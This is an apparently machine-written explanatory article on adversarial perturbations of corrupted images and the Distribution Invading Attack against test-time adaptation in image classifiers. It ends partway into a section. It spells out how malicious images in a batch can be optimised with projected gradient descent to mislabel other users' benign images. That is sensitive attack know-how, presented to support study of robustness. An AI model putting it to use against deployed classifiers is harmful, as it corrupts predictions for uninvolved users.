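# L-infinity adversarial examples built on corrupted images, and what they show about the risks of test-time adaptation

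## Image corruptions, test-time adaptation and adversarial perturbations

An L-infinity adversarial example built on a corrupted image starts with a picture that already has an ordinary defect, such as noise, blur or snow. An attacker then adds a small computed alteration that changes no pixel value by more than a fixed amount. Researchers know this construction best from attacks on test-time adaptation (TTA), a family of methods in which an image classifier adjusts itself to each incoming batch of images before labeling them. Because the adjustment depends on the whole batch, a few malicious images can change the labels that other people's untouched images receive. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced this as the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA), and its experiments supply most of the early measurements.

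### Common corruptions

Corruptions degrade an image but are not designed to fool a classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard test collection in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption and applied them to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large set of pictures in 1,000 classes.

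| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | lighting and object colour, stretching of small regions, enlarging a small image, lossy storage |

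Each type of corruption comes at five severities, so ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. The mildest corruptions are barely noticeable, while Hendrycks and Dietterich call the harshest "pulverizing". Corruptions also vary within a severity level. Every fog cloud, for example, is unique to its image. The same method turns the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, into CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

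Networks of that period performed poorly on corrupted images. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, labels about 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) reported that its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 39.2%, averaged over all corruption types and severities.

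A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers (activations) recording how strongly some feature is present at each location. During training, each layer adapts to activations with a certain average and spread. Fog or noise shifts both, so the later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) plotted these activations for CIFAR-10-C and found that they drifted outside the training range, with accuracy and the reliability of the network's confidence falling as the drift grew. Schneider and colleagues found a matching pattern on ImageNet-C, where the distance between the clean and corrupted statistics tracked the error rate, most closely among corruptions within one group. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests correcting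 the average and spread as a remedy.

### Test-time adaptation

Most convolutional networks already contain a component that does this kind of correction. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, devised it to speed up training. Take one channel $c$, and a batch of $N$ images in which that channel is a grid of height $H$ and width $W$. The layer first computes the channel's mean and variance over all images and all locations:

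$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} x^{(c)}_{nhw}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}\left(x^{(c)}_{nhw}-\mu_c\right)^2$$

It then rescales every activation $x$ in the channel:

$$y = \gamma_c\,\frac{x-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\kappa}}+\beta_c$$

Here $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$ are learned parameters. The batch-normalisation statistics $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are computed from the current batch during training. After training, Ioffe and Szegedy replace them with fixed values estimated from the training data, because "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically".

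Test-time batch normalisation (TeBN), which Nado and colleagues proposed as prediction-time batch normalisation, reverses that choice. Each normalisation layer in turn discards its stored statistics, computes new ones from the activations it receives for the test batch, and rescales those activations with them. The method needs no labels or gradients and does not change the learned weights. Its inventors describe it as a one-line code change.

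Suppose that a channel had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and that fog moves it to mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Normalizing with the stored training statistics leaves an activation of 5 at 5, far outside the usual range. Normalizing with the statistics of the foggy batch turns it into (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which is within the range the next layer can handle. DIA exploits the fact that this mean and standard deviation depend on every image in the batch.

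Statistics estimated from very few images are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues found that ResNet-50 needed about eight images per batch before statistics computed from the batch outperformed the stored ones, and that the benefit levelled off at around 16 to 32 images. Averaging the two helps with smaller batches. With batches of eight, this averaging raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.6%. Using statistics from all 50,000 images of a given corruption and severity raised it to 50.7%.

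TENT goes a step further and changes some of the learned parameters as well. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, built it on entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is. For predicted class probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

With two classes and natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has entropy 0.69, while a confident prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has entropy 0.33. Wang and colleagues observed that low-entropy predictions are more often right and that entropy rises as corruption gets worse. Entropy can therefore serve as a proxy for the error rate when the images have no labels.

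For each batch, TENT runs the images through the network with fresh statistics, as TeBN does, and computes the average entropy of the predictions. It then computes how a small change in each $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ would alter that average, and takes one small step in the direction that lowers it. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and all other weights stay fixed. The entropy step also needs a batch, because with a single image the network could reach zero entropy by putting all its probability on whichever class was already ahead. Sharing the parameters across many images prevents this. By default, TENT predicts on each batch before updating, so the update helps only from the next batch onwards. Wu and colleagues reversed this order in 2023, updating on a batch and then predicting on it.

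Pseudo-labelling, a closely related method, treats the network's most likely class as the true label and adjusts the parameters to fit it. Variants use the full set of predicted probabilities instead of the top class, or a loss function that tolerates wrong labels better. All of these methods learn from predictions that may be wrong, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, warns that entropy minimisation can let errors accumulate during adaptation. Later methods try to limit this accumulation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes one of them, EATA, a successor to TENT that updates only on images whose entropy is below a threshold.

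Wang and colleagues report error rates at severity 5, the harshest level, averaged over the corruption types. These error rates show how much each ingredient contributes.

| Method | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| TeBN | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| TENT | 14.3% | 37.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, TeBN alone accounts for 23.5 of the 26.5 points that TENT removes, and learning from entropy on top of the new statistics accounts for the other 3.

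The 2023 experiments on DIA used milder corruptions. Wu and colleagues tested TeBN, TENT and four forms of pseudo-labelling at severity 3, in batches of 200 images, with a 26-layer ResNet on the two CIFAR benchmarks and ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Adaptation raised accuracy over the unadapted network by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, more than 10 on CIFAR-100-C and more than 12 on ImageNet-C. They then repeated the test with the stored training statistics left in place, so that the methods could adjust only the scales and shifts. They left out TeBN, which without fresh statistics is just the original network. The gains disappeared, with a loss they put at roughly 15% to 50%. A defender therefore cannot return to the safe, fixed statistics and keep the benefit of adaptation, because the batch statistics that expose the method to attack also produce most of the accuracy gain.

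Re-estimating the normalisation statistics has limits that affect how many systems would use it. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, confirmed that it helps on corrupted images, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 72.3% to 83.6% across all severities. But it lowered accuracy by two percentage points on clean CIFAR-10, and from 63.2% to 60.9% on ImageNetV2, a fresh collection of undamaged photographs. The method also assumes that the test images contain a normal mix of classes. On corrupted images from a single CIFAR-10 class, accuracy fell below 50%, because the average activation in the deeper layers carries information about the class, and normalising removes it.

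Adaptation also seems to help less when a model has been trained on far more data. Schneider and colleagues measured networks' error on ImageNet-C relative to that of AlexNet, an early deep network. For a model trained only on ImageNet, new normalization statistics cut this relative error from 66.6% to 56.7%. The same architecture, first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, improved only from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a larger model trained the same way got slightly worse. Operators probably have the most reason to use TeBN, and so the most exposure to malicious images, when a modest model receives a steady stream of images with one kind of damage, such as those from a factory camera with a dirty lens.

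### Adversarial perturbations

Corruption benchmarks measure average performance under damage that arises by chance. Research on adversarial examples asks about the worst case: among all the small changes someone could make to an image, is there one that produces the wrong label? The question needs a definition of "small", and the usual one is a norm, a single number for the size of a change. Write $\delta_i$ for the change to pixel value $i$. The two most common norms are

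$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any single value, while the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which depends on every change.

In a grey image of three pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, changing the pixels by +8, −8 and +8 gives an L-infinity norm of 8 and an L2 norm of √192, about 13.9. Raising one pixel by 12 and leaving the other two unchanged gives 12 for both norms. An L-infinity limit of 8 therefore allows only the first change, while an L2 limit of 12.5 allows only the second. Papers usually write the L-infinity limit, epsilon or $\epsilon$, as a fraction of the full scale, here 8/255, or about 3%. The images within this limit form a cube around the original, called the L-infinity ball or, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the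 "max norm box".

An L-infinity budget of 8 levels rules out conspicuous changes to individual pixels but lets the attacker alter all of them at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and each may change by up to 8 levels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the L-infinity ball, the set of all images within the budget, to capture which images look alike to people, but they note that more comprehensive measures of similarity remain to be developed.

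An attacker who knows the network's weights can find a harmful change inside the ball by computing a gradient, which measures how the network's loss (its degree of error) responds to each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. It uses only the sign of the gradient because this yields the largest perturbation that an L-infinity limit allows, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

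Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces that single step with many smaller ones. It starts at the original image, or at a random point in the ball, computes the gradient and shifts each pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the loss. It then resets any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8, for example, a pixel that began at 150 and reached 160 returns to 158. PGD also keeps every value between 0 and 255 so that the result remains a valid image. It then computes a new gradient from the altered image and repeats the process. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker instead steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based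 attacks would do little better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

### What the attacker alters and whose prediction changes

PGD is a general tool, and attacks that use similar mathematics can differ a great deal in what they require and whom they harm.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Whose prediction changes |
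|---|---|---|
| Evasion | an image submitted for classification | that same image |
| Training-data poisoning | examples in the training set, before the model is in use | unaltered images that the finished model sees later |
| Malicious images in a test batch | the attacker's own images, submitted while the model is in use | benign images from other users in the batch |

Most work on adversarial examples concerns evasion, in which the attacker has to change the picture that the network will misread. Users can prevent this by denying the attacker access to the picture. Poisoning can make the network misread pictures that the attacker never touches, but only through the training data, and developers can guard against it by using a reliable source and keeping the data secure.

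An attack through the test batch can change the prediction for an image even when that image is intact and the training data is clean, because the prediction also depends on the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues consider an attack that gives one chosen benign image, the target image, a label of the attacker's choice, and another that raises the error rate on all benign images. Neither can work against a conventional network with fixed statistics, because the images in a batch do not influence one another in such a network.

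This attack is closer to data poisoning than it appears in the table. A method such as TENT trains on the test batch, if only for one step, so a malicious image briefly serves as training data. Wu and colleagues distinguish the two by access. Their attacker only needs to submit unlabelled images to a running service, which they expect to be monitored less than a training set. This makes it easier to introduce malicious images, but the whole attack is not easy, because they also assume the attacker knows the model's current weights and can read the other images in the batch.

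## The L-infinity ball around a corrupted image

Let $x$ be a clean image and $C$ a corruption, such as fog at severity 3. The corrupted base image is $C(x)$, and the attacker submits

$$x_{\text{mal}} = C(x)+\delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad 0 \le C(x)_i+\delta_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so one level of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255. The first condition is the L-infinity budget, and the second keeps the result a valid image. Each base value $b$ can therefore take any value from $\max(0,\,b-\epsilon)$ to $\min(1,\,b+\epsilon)$, independently of the others.

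The attacker adds $\delta$ after the corruption, so the network receives exactly the perturbation the attacker computed. Adding it first would give $C(x+\delta)$, a different attack in which the fog or blur also acts on the perturbation.

Computing $\delta$ requires $C(x)$ but not $x$. An attacker whose camera has a dirty lens may never have had a clean version of the picture. An attacker who applies the corruption must first choose one corrupted version, because many corruptions are partly random and a second run would produce a different base image. Wu and colleagues avoid this by starting from images in the corrupted test sets.

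### One step of projected gradient descent

The attacker needs an attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. In the Distribution Invading Attack, each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) applies the rule

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ stands for the clipping, first to the budget and then to the valid pixel range. The order of the two makes no difference, since the base value lies inside both permitted ranges. Because only the sign of the gradient counts, a pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.

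An ordinary evasion attack uses the same rule with a plus sign, because it raises the network's loss on the attacked image. Wu and colleagues instead lower a loss defined on other images in the batch. This changes the gradient but not the set of permitted images.

If corruption changes a pixel value from 120 to 181, a budget of 8 levels lets the attacker choose any value from 173 to 189. Pixel values cannot exceed 255, so the attacker can lower a corrupted value of 252 by 8 levels but raise it by only 3. A corrupted value of 255 can only be lowered, which leaves 9 possible values instead of 17. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels fully dark or fully bright, and strong brightening both push many values to an end of the scale, so they leave the attacker somewhat less freedom than the nominal budget suggests.

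Wu and colleagues start from $\delta=0$ and take 500 steps of 1/255 each. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value can reach the edge of the permitted range in eight steps. The remaining steps let the attack reverse earlier changes as the rest of the image changes. Each step is one 8-bit level, so if the base image has whole 8-bit values, the finished image does too, and the attacker can save it in a lossless format without losing part of the attack to rounding.

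Most of the 2023 experiments set no budget. They used the same procedure but skipped the clipping to the budget, so the valid pixel range was the only limit. Crossing that range takes 255 steps, so 500 were enough to turn any base image into any other. Wu and colleagues note that more steps, or several random starting points, would make the attack stronger. Their success rates may therefore understate what an attacker with the same access could achieve.

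### Distance from the clean image

The pixel that began at 120 can finish at 189, which is 69 levels from its clean value, even though the budget is 8. The corruption accounts for 61 of those levels. For a whole image, the same reasoning gives

$$\|C(x)-x\|_\infty-\epsilon \;\le\; \|x_{\text{mal}}-x\|_\infty \;\le\; \|C(x)-x\|_\infty+\epsilon$$

Epsilon bounds the distance from the corrupted image, not from the clean one. If the corruption moves any value by more than twice epsilon, here 16 levels, no image lies within epsilon of both the clean image and the corrupted one. Corruptions usually move some values much further than that. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or 25.5 levels, moves more than half of all values by over 16 levels.

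A test that finds no adversarial example within 8/255 of a clean photograph gives no direct evidence about the foggy version, because a test of the foggy version would search a different set of images.

The usual justification for the budget may not hold for corrupted images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of networks by their resistance to attack, use thresholds small enough that the true label should stay the same for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. A heavily corrupted picture lies outside that distribution, and its content may already be hard to make out before the attack. Eight levels are also a larger share of the contrast in a washed-out picture than in a crisp one. If fog reduces the difference between an object and its background from 80 levels to 20, an attacker can reduce it to 4 by brightening the darker side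 by 8 and darkening the brighter side by 8.

The corrupted image is still a sensible reference point for some purposes. For example, someone checking a batch of foggy pictures has no clean originals to compare them with.

### Errors in noise and the distance to an adversarial example

In the simplest use of this construction, the network labels the attacked image itself. Random noise can move such an image a long way without changing its label, but a far smaller computed perturbation often changes it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, derived a formula that connects the two.

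They take a clean image $x_0$ that the network labels correctly and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of noisy copies that the network mislabels. Suppose the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, is flat, and let $d$ be its L2 distance from $x_0$.

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The network makes an error when this number exceeds $d$, which happens with probability $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

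$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. With $\sigma=0.1$, the nearest error is therefore at an L2 distance of about 0.23 from the clean image.

The number of pixels matters only because it affects the size of the noise. A typical noisy copy lies at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ from the original, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. With three values, this distance is 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. Almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary, so it does little harm. An attacker who knows the gradient can direct the entire perturbation toward the boundary.

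The formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian, has equal strength in every pixel value, and does not change the correct label. It also assumes that the boundary is flat over the distances in question. The formula ignores the clipping of noisy pixels to the valid range, and it gives an L2 distance, not an L-infinity one.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for a nearby error. They tested ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, networks trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.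 PGD does not always find the nearest error, so the true distances could be somewhat shorter than the measured ones.

One of their examples, a photograph of a panda, shows how approximate the relation can be for an individual image. At $\sigma=0.08$, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From this rate, the formula estimates that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur. The error rate for one wrong class estimates the distance to that class only, and other errors may be much closer.

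#### Starting from the noisy image

So far the distance runs from the clean image, whereas a malicious image starts from a corrupted one. Ford and colleagues cover this case with a theorem about Gaussian distributions, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If the network mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, and $\mu$ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

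$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

This is the same expression as before, but it holds for any network and any shape of error region, not just a flat boundary. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender because it makes the median distance equal to this upper limit. If the network mislabels at least half of the noisy copies, the median distance is zero, because those copies are errors before any attack.

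Ford and colleagues compared real networks with this limit by running 200 steps of PGD on each of 1,000 noisy copies of every test image. All five networks they tested were already close to the limit, so reshaping the boundary without lowering the error rate in noise can make noisy images only a little harder to attack. Making them much harder to attack requires a far lower error rate. At $\sigma=0.1$, a median distance of 0.5 requires the network to mislabel fewer than about 3 in 10 million noisy copies.

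These are L2 distances, and converting them into L-infinity budgets requires knowing how strongly each pixel value influences the decision. For a flat boundary, the attacker moves every value by the same amount, up or down, whichever brings the image closer to the boundary. Covering an L2 distance $d$ this way takes a budget of $d/\|w\|_1$, where $w$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image matter equally, this sum is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, so a distance of 0.23 corresponds to a budget of roughly 1/255, which is one intensity level. If a single value decides the label, the attacker has to change it by the full 0.23, or about 59 levels. Networks combine information from many pixels, so budgets of a few levels are often enough.

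The theorem explains why a noisy base image gives an attacker a good starting point, but it covers only Gaussian noise. Fog, blur and snow change neighbouring pixels together, and no comparable formula links the error rate on those corruptions to how far an attacker has to move the image. The evidence for these corruptions comes from running attacks on corrupted test sets.

### Robust accuracy on corrupted test sets

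The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Checking every perturbation is infeasible for large networks, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the network still labels correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. Croce and colleagues warn that an attack with a badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a network look more robust than it is.

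They therefore use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a given wrong label, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

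RobustBench excludes networks that run an optimisation loop while they classify, including defences that adapt at test time, because standard attacks do not evaluate them reliably. The measurements below therefore describe networks that stay fixed after training, under attacks on the image being classified. They do not measure how one image affects the classification of another.

In an appendix, Croce and colleagues apply AutoAttack to CIFAR-10-C, with the ball centered on the corrupted image. They find that adversarially trained networks keep their robustness under this and other changes of dataset, and that networks with higher robust accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 tend to have higher robust accuracy on the corrupted images. An ordinarily trained network had 0% robust accuracy.

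*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined the same question on a much larger scale and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. According to its project page, the earlier analysis covered 39 networks and three changes of dataset. The new one covered 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained, in about 60,700 evaluations. For each dataset, the tests used all 15 corruptions at all five severities, plus four sets of images that differ from the training data in natural ways, such as drawings and other artistic renditions. The budgets were the same as in RobustBench.

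Li and colleagues used an attack called MM5, which is about 32 times as fast as AutoAttack, because running AutoAttack 80 times per network would have taken too long. On the clean test sets, the two attacks' results differed by an average of 0.16 percentage points.

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for networks trained against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, and by 27 points for those trained on ImageNet. These averages give half the weight to the corruptions and half to the natural changes, so they do not isolate the effect of corruption. The CIFAR-10 results for individual corruptions do:

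| Corruption | Average fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 32 points |
| Fog | 30 points |
| Impulse noise | 12 points |
| Gaussian noise | 9 points |
| Shot noise | 8 points |

Contrast loss and fog both shrink the differences between neighbouring regions, while the attacker can still change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. This is a plausible reason for the large effect of these two corruptions, although the benchmark does not test it separately.

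The two studies are compatible, because networks can keep their ranking even if they all lose a large part of their robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues emphasise that some robustness remains and that the ranking is largely unchanged. Li and colleagues also find a strong correlation, but they measure how much robustness is lost as well.

#### Why robust accuracy falls

Robust accuracy could be lower on corrupted images because the network mislabels more of them before the attack begins, or because the attack defeats more of the images that the network would otherwise get right. Li and colleagues also published AutoAttack results for ten networks, with the corruptions at severity 3, which we can use to roughly separate these two effects. The last column of this table divides robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy, which gives the share of correct predictions that survive the attack. "Shifted"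 again means the equal mix of corruptions and natural changes.

| Network | Accuracy, original → shifted | Robust accuracy, original → shifted | Correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.6% → 67.0% | 55.6% → 34.6% | 66% → 52% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% → 70.5% | 56.3% → 34.7% | 64% → 49% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.1% → 27.6% | 34.7% → 10.5% | 54% → 38% |
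| ImageNet, small vision transformer | 72.6% → 39.8% | 48.1% → 17.5% | 66% → 44% |

Both effects are present. If the attack had defeated the same share of correct predictions as it did on clean images, the ImageNet ResNet-50 would have kept a robust accuracy of about 15% instead of 10.5%. Therefore, about 20 of the 24 points it lost come from images that it mislabelled even before the attack, and only about 4 from greater vulnerability of the rest. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the figures are about 12 and 9 points. An image that the network still labels correctly after corruption is probably closer to the decision boundary than it was before, which would make it easier to attack.

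Li and colleagues also report that the most robust networks lose the most. The robust accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, a loss of 26 points, while that of a much weaker one fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, a loss of 18. Stronger networks lose more points partly because they start with higher accuracy. The better network kept a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy, 63% against 58%.

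Some networks also did far worse than average. One network trained with a method called HAT lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9, and 43 points under impulse noise. Three other HAT networks did not show this collapse, so the cause seems to lie in the details of one training run. Networks trained with certain kinds of data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, were also prone to such collapses. A good score on clean images therefore does not rule out a severe weakness to attacks on noisy ones.

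For most corruptions, robust accuracy on the corrupted images rises in a nearly straight line with robust accuracy on the originals. For fog on ImageNet the slope is only about 0.1, so a gain of 10 points in robust accuracy on the original images comes with a gain of about 1 point on the foggy ones. Li and colleagues extended these lines to a hypothetical network with perfect robust accuracy on the original images, and predicted that its robust accuracy would be only 66% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on corrupted ImageNet images. This estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond any existing network, and the straight line fits less well for noise, fog and contrast than for other corruptions. The estimate is therefore better evidence of a weakness in current training methods than of a fixed limit on robustness.

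#### Training for corruptions alone

Li and colleagues tested two leading networks built to handle corruptions well, and under attack both mislabelled almost every image. Such networks might seem safer starting points, since Ford and colleagues link errors in noise to adversarial examples. Without an attack, CARD-Deck labelled 96.5% of the original CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% of the altered ones correctly, well above the adversarially trained networks. Under attack, its accuracy was 1.0% on the original images and 0.5% on the altered ones, while PLAT's was 0.1% and 0.0%.

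This does not contradict the formula. If a network mislabels only one noisy copy in a billion at $\sigma=0.1$, a flat boundary would be at a distance of 0.60. If all 3,072 pixel values mattered equally, an attacker could cross it with a budget of 3/255, well under the usual 8/255. An attack can therefore succeed even when the error rate on noisy copies is too low for accuracy on a corruption benchmark to distinguish it from zero.

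*Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (2024) also attacks CIFAR-10-C images, but with budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, or about 26 and 77 levels. The undefended network's accuracy fell to nearly zero on most corruptions, which adds little because an ordinary network already scores 0% in RobustBench's test at 8/255. The study also reports a substantial improvement from its refinement method, which uses LIME, a tool for identifying the parts of an input that drive a prediction. Its tests used the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and at budgets this large, a network may score well only because the attack is weak. AutoAttack would be a more demanding test.

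## How a malicious image changes predictions on other images

The attacks on corrupted test sets make a network mislabel the image that the attacker perturbed. In the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA), malicious images instead change the predictions on benign images in the same batch. They can do this by changing the batch-normalisation statistics and, in methods such as TENT, the loss that updates the network's scales and shifts.

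### The attacker's problem

Split a test batch $X$ into malicious images $X_{\text{mal}}$ and benign images $X_{\text{ben}}$. Wu and colleagues divide the numbers inside the network into the scales and shifts that test-time adaptation (TTA) updates, $\theta_A$, the batch-normalisation statistics, $\theta_B$, and everything else, $\theta_F$, which stays fixed. The attacker then wants to solve

$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(f(\cdot\,;\theta^*(X))\big)$$

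where the adapted network $\theta^*(X)$ consists of $\theta_F$ together with

$$\theta_B'=\{\mu(X),\sigma^2(X)\}, \qquad \theta_A^*=\arg\min_{\theta_A}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TTA}}(X;\theta_A,\theta_B',\theta_F)$$

The outer minimisation is the attacker's search for harmful images. The inner one is the operator's adaptation method, which adjusts scales and shifts to lower its own loss, such as the entropy of the predictions. The two are nested because the attacker cannot tell how well an image works without knowing which network the adaptation will produce from it.

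Poisoning a training set leads to a problem of the same form, with an entire training run as the inner part. The inner part of DIA is much smaller, since most TTA methods take a single gradient step per batch:

$$\theta_A'=\theta_A-\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{TTA}}(X)}{\partial\theta_A}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate of the adaptation.

Solving the problem as stated requires the model's current weights and every benign image in the batch. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) lists several later attacks that require only the initial weights and no access to other users' images, including the one in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024). Like DIA, these attacks exploit the link between images in a batch.

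### Three objectives

The attacker sets a goal by choosing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. All three versions use cross-entropy (CE), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a certain label. A probability of 0.1 gives a cross-entropy of 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11.

| Goal | Loss that the attacker minimises | Labels the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | $\text{CE}(f(x_{\text{tgt}}),\,y_{\text{tgt}})$ | the wrong label chosen for the target image |
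| Indiscriminate | $-\text{CE}(f(X_{\text{ben}}),\,y_{\text{ben}})$ | the correct labels of all benign images |
| Targeted, with other predictions preserved | $\text{CE}(f(x_{\text{tgt}}),\,y_{\text{tgt}})+\omega\,\text{CE}(f(X_{\text{other}}),\,y_{\text{other}})$ | the chosen wrong label and the correct labels of the other benign images |

The targeted loss falls as the target image $x_{\text{tgt}}$ becomes more likely to receive the chosen label $y_{\text{tgt}}$. It does not include the predictions on the other benign images, $X_{\text{other}}$, so minimizing it may make those predictions less accurate too, which an operator could notice. The third loss therefore adds a penalty for errors on those images, weighted by $\omega$.

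The indiscriminate loss has a minus sign because the attacker wants to raise the cross-entropy of the correct labels. The loss is an average over images, so the attack can improve it by making the prediction for an already misclassified image more wrong, without causing any new errors. The resulting error rates may therefore be lower than in the worst case.

### The algorithm

Wu and colleagues solve all three versions with the same loop of projected gradient descent (PGD). Its inputs are the current model, the batch, the goal, the step size, the number of steps and the L-infinity budget. The perturbation of each malicious image starts at zero. Each pass through the loop then does the following:

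1. It adds the current perturbations to the malicious images and puts the results in the batch with the unaltered benign images.
2. It runs the whole batch through the network and computes new batch-normalisation statistics, layer by layer.
3. It can also carry out the adaptation method's own gradient step on the scales and shifts. This step is optional.
4. It assembles the adapted network from the new statistics, the scales and shifts, and the fixed weights.
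5. With this network, it computes the attack loss and the loss's gradient with respect to the perturbations, then takes one PGD step and clips the result.

The algorithm is the same with or without a budget, except for the clipping at the end of the fifth step.

After 500 passes, the attacker submits the finished images. The operator's system then adapts to the batch as usual and labels every image. The attacker has to repeat the calculation for each new batch because the benign images also affect the statistics.

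### How one activation affects another

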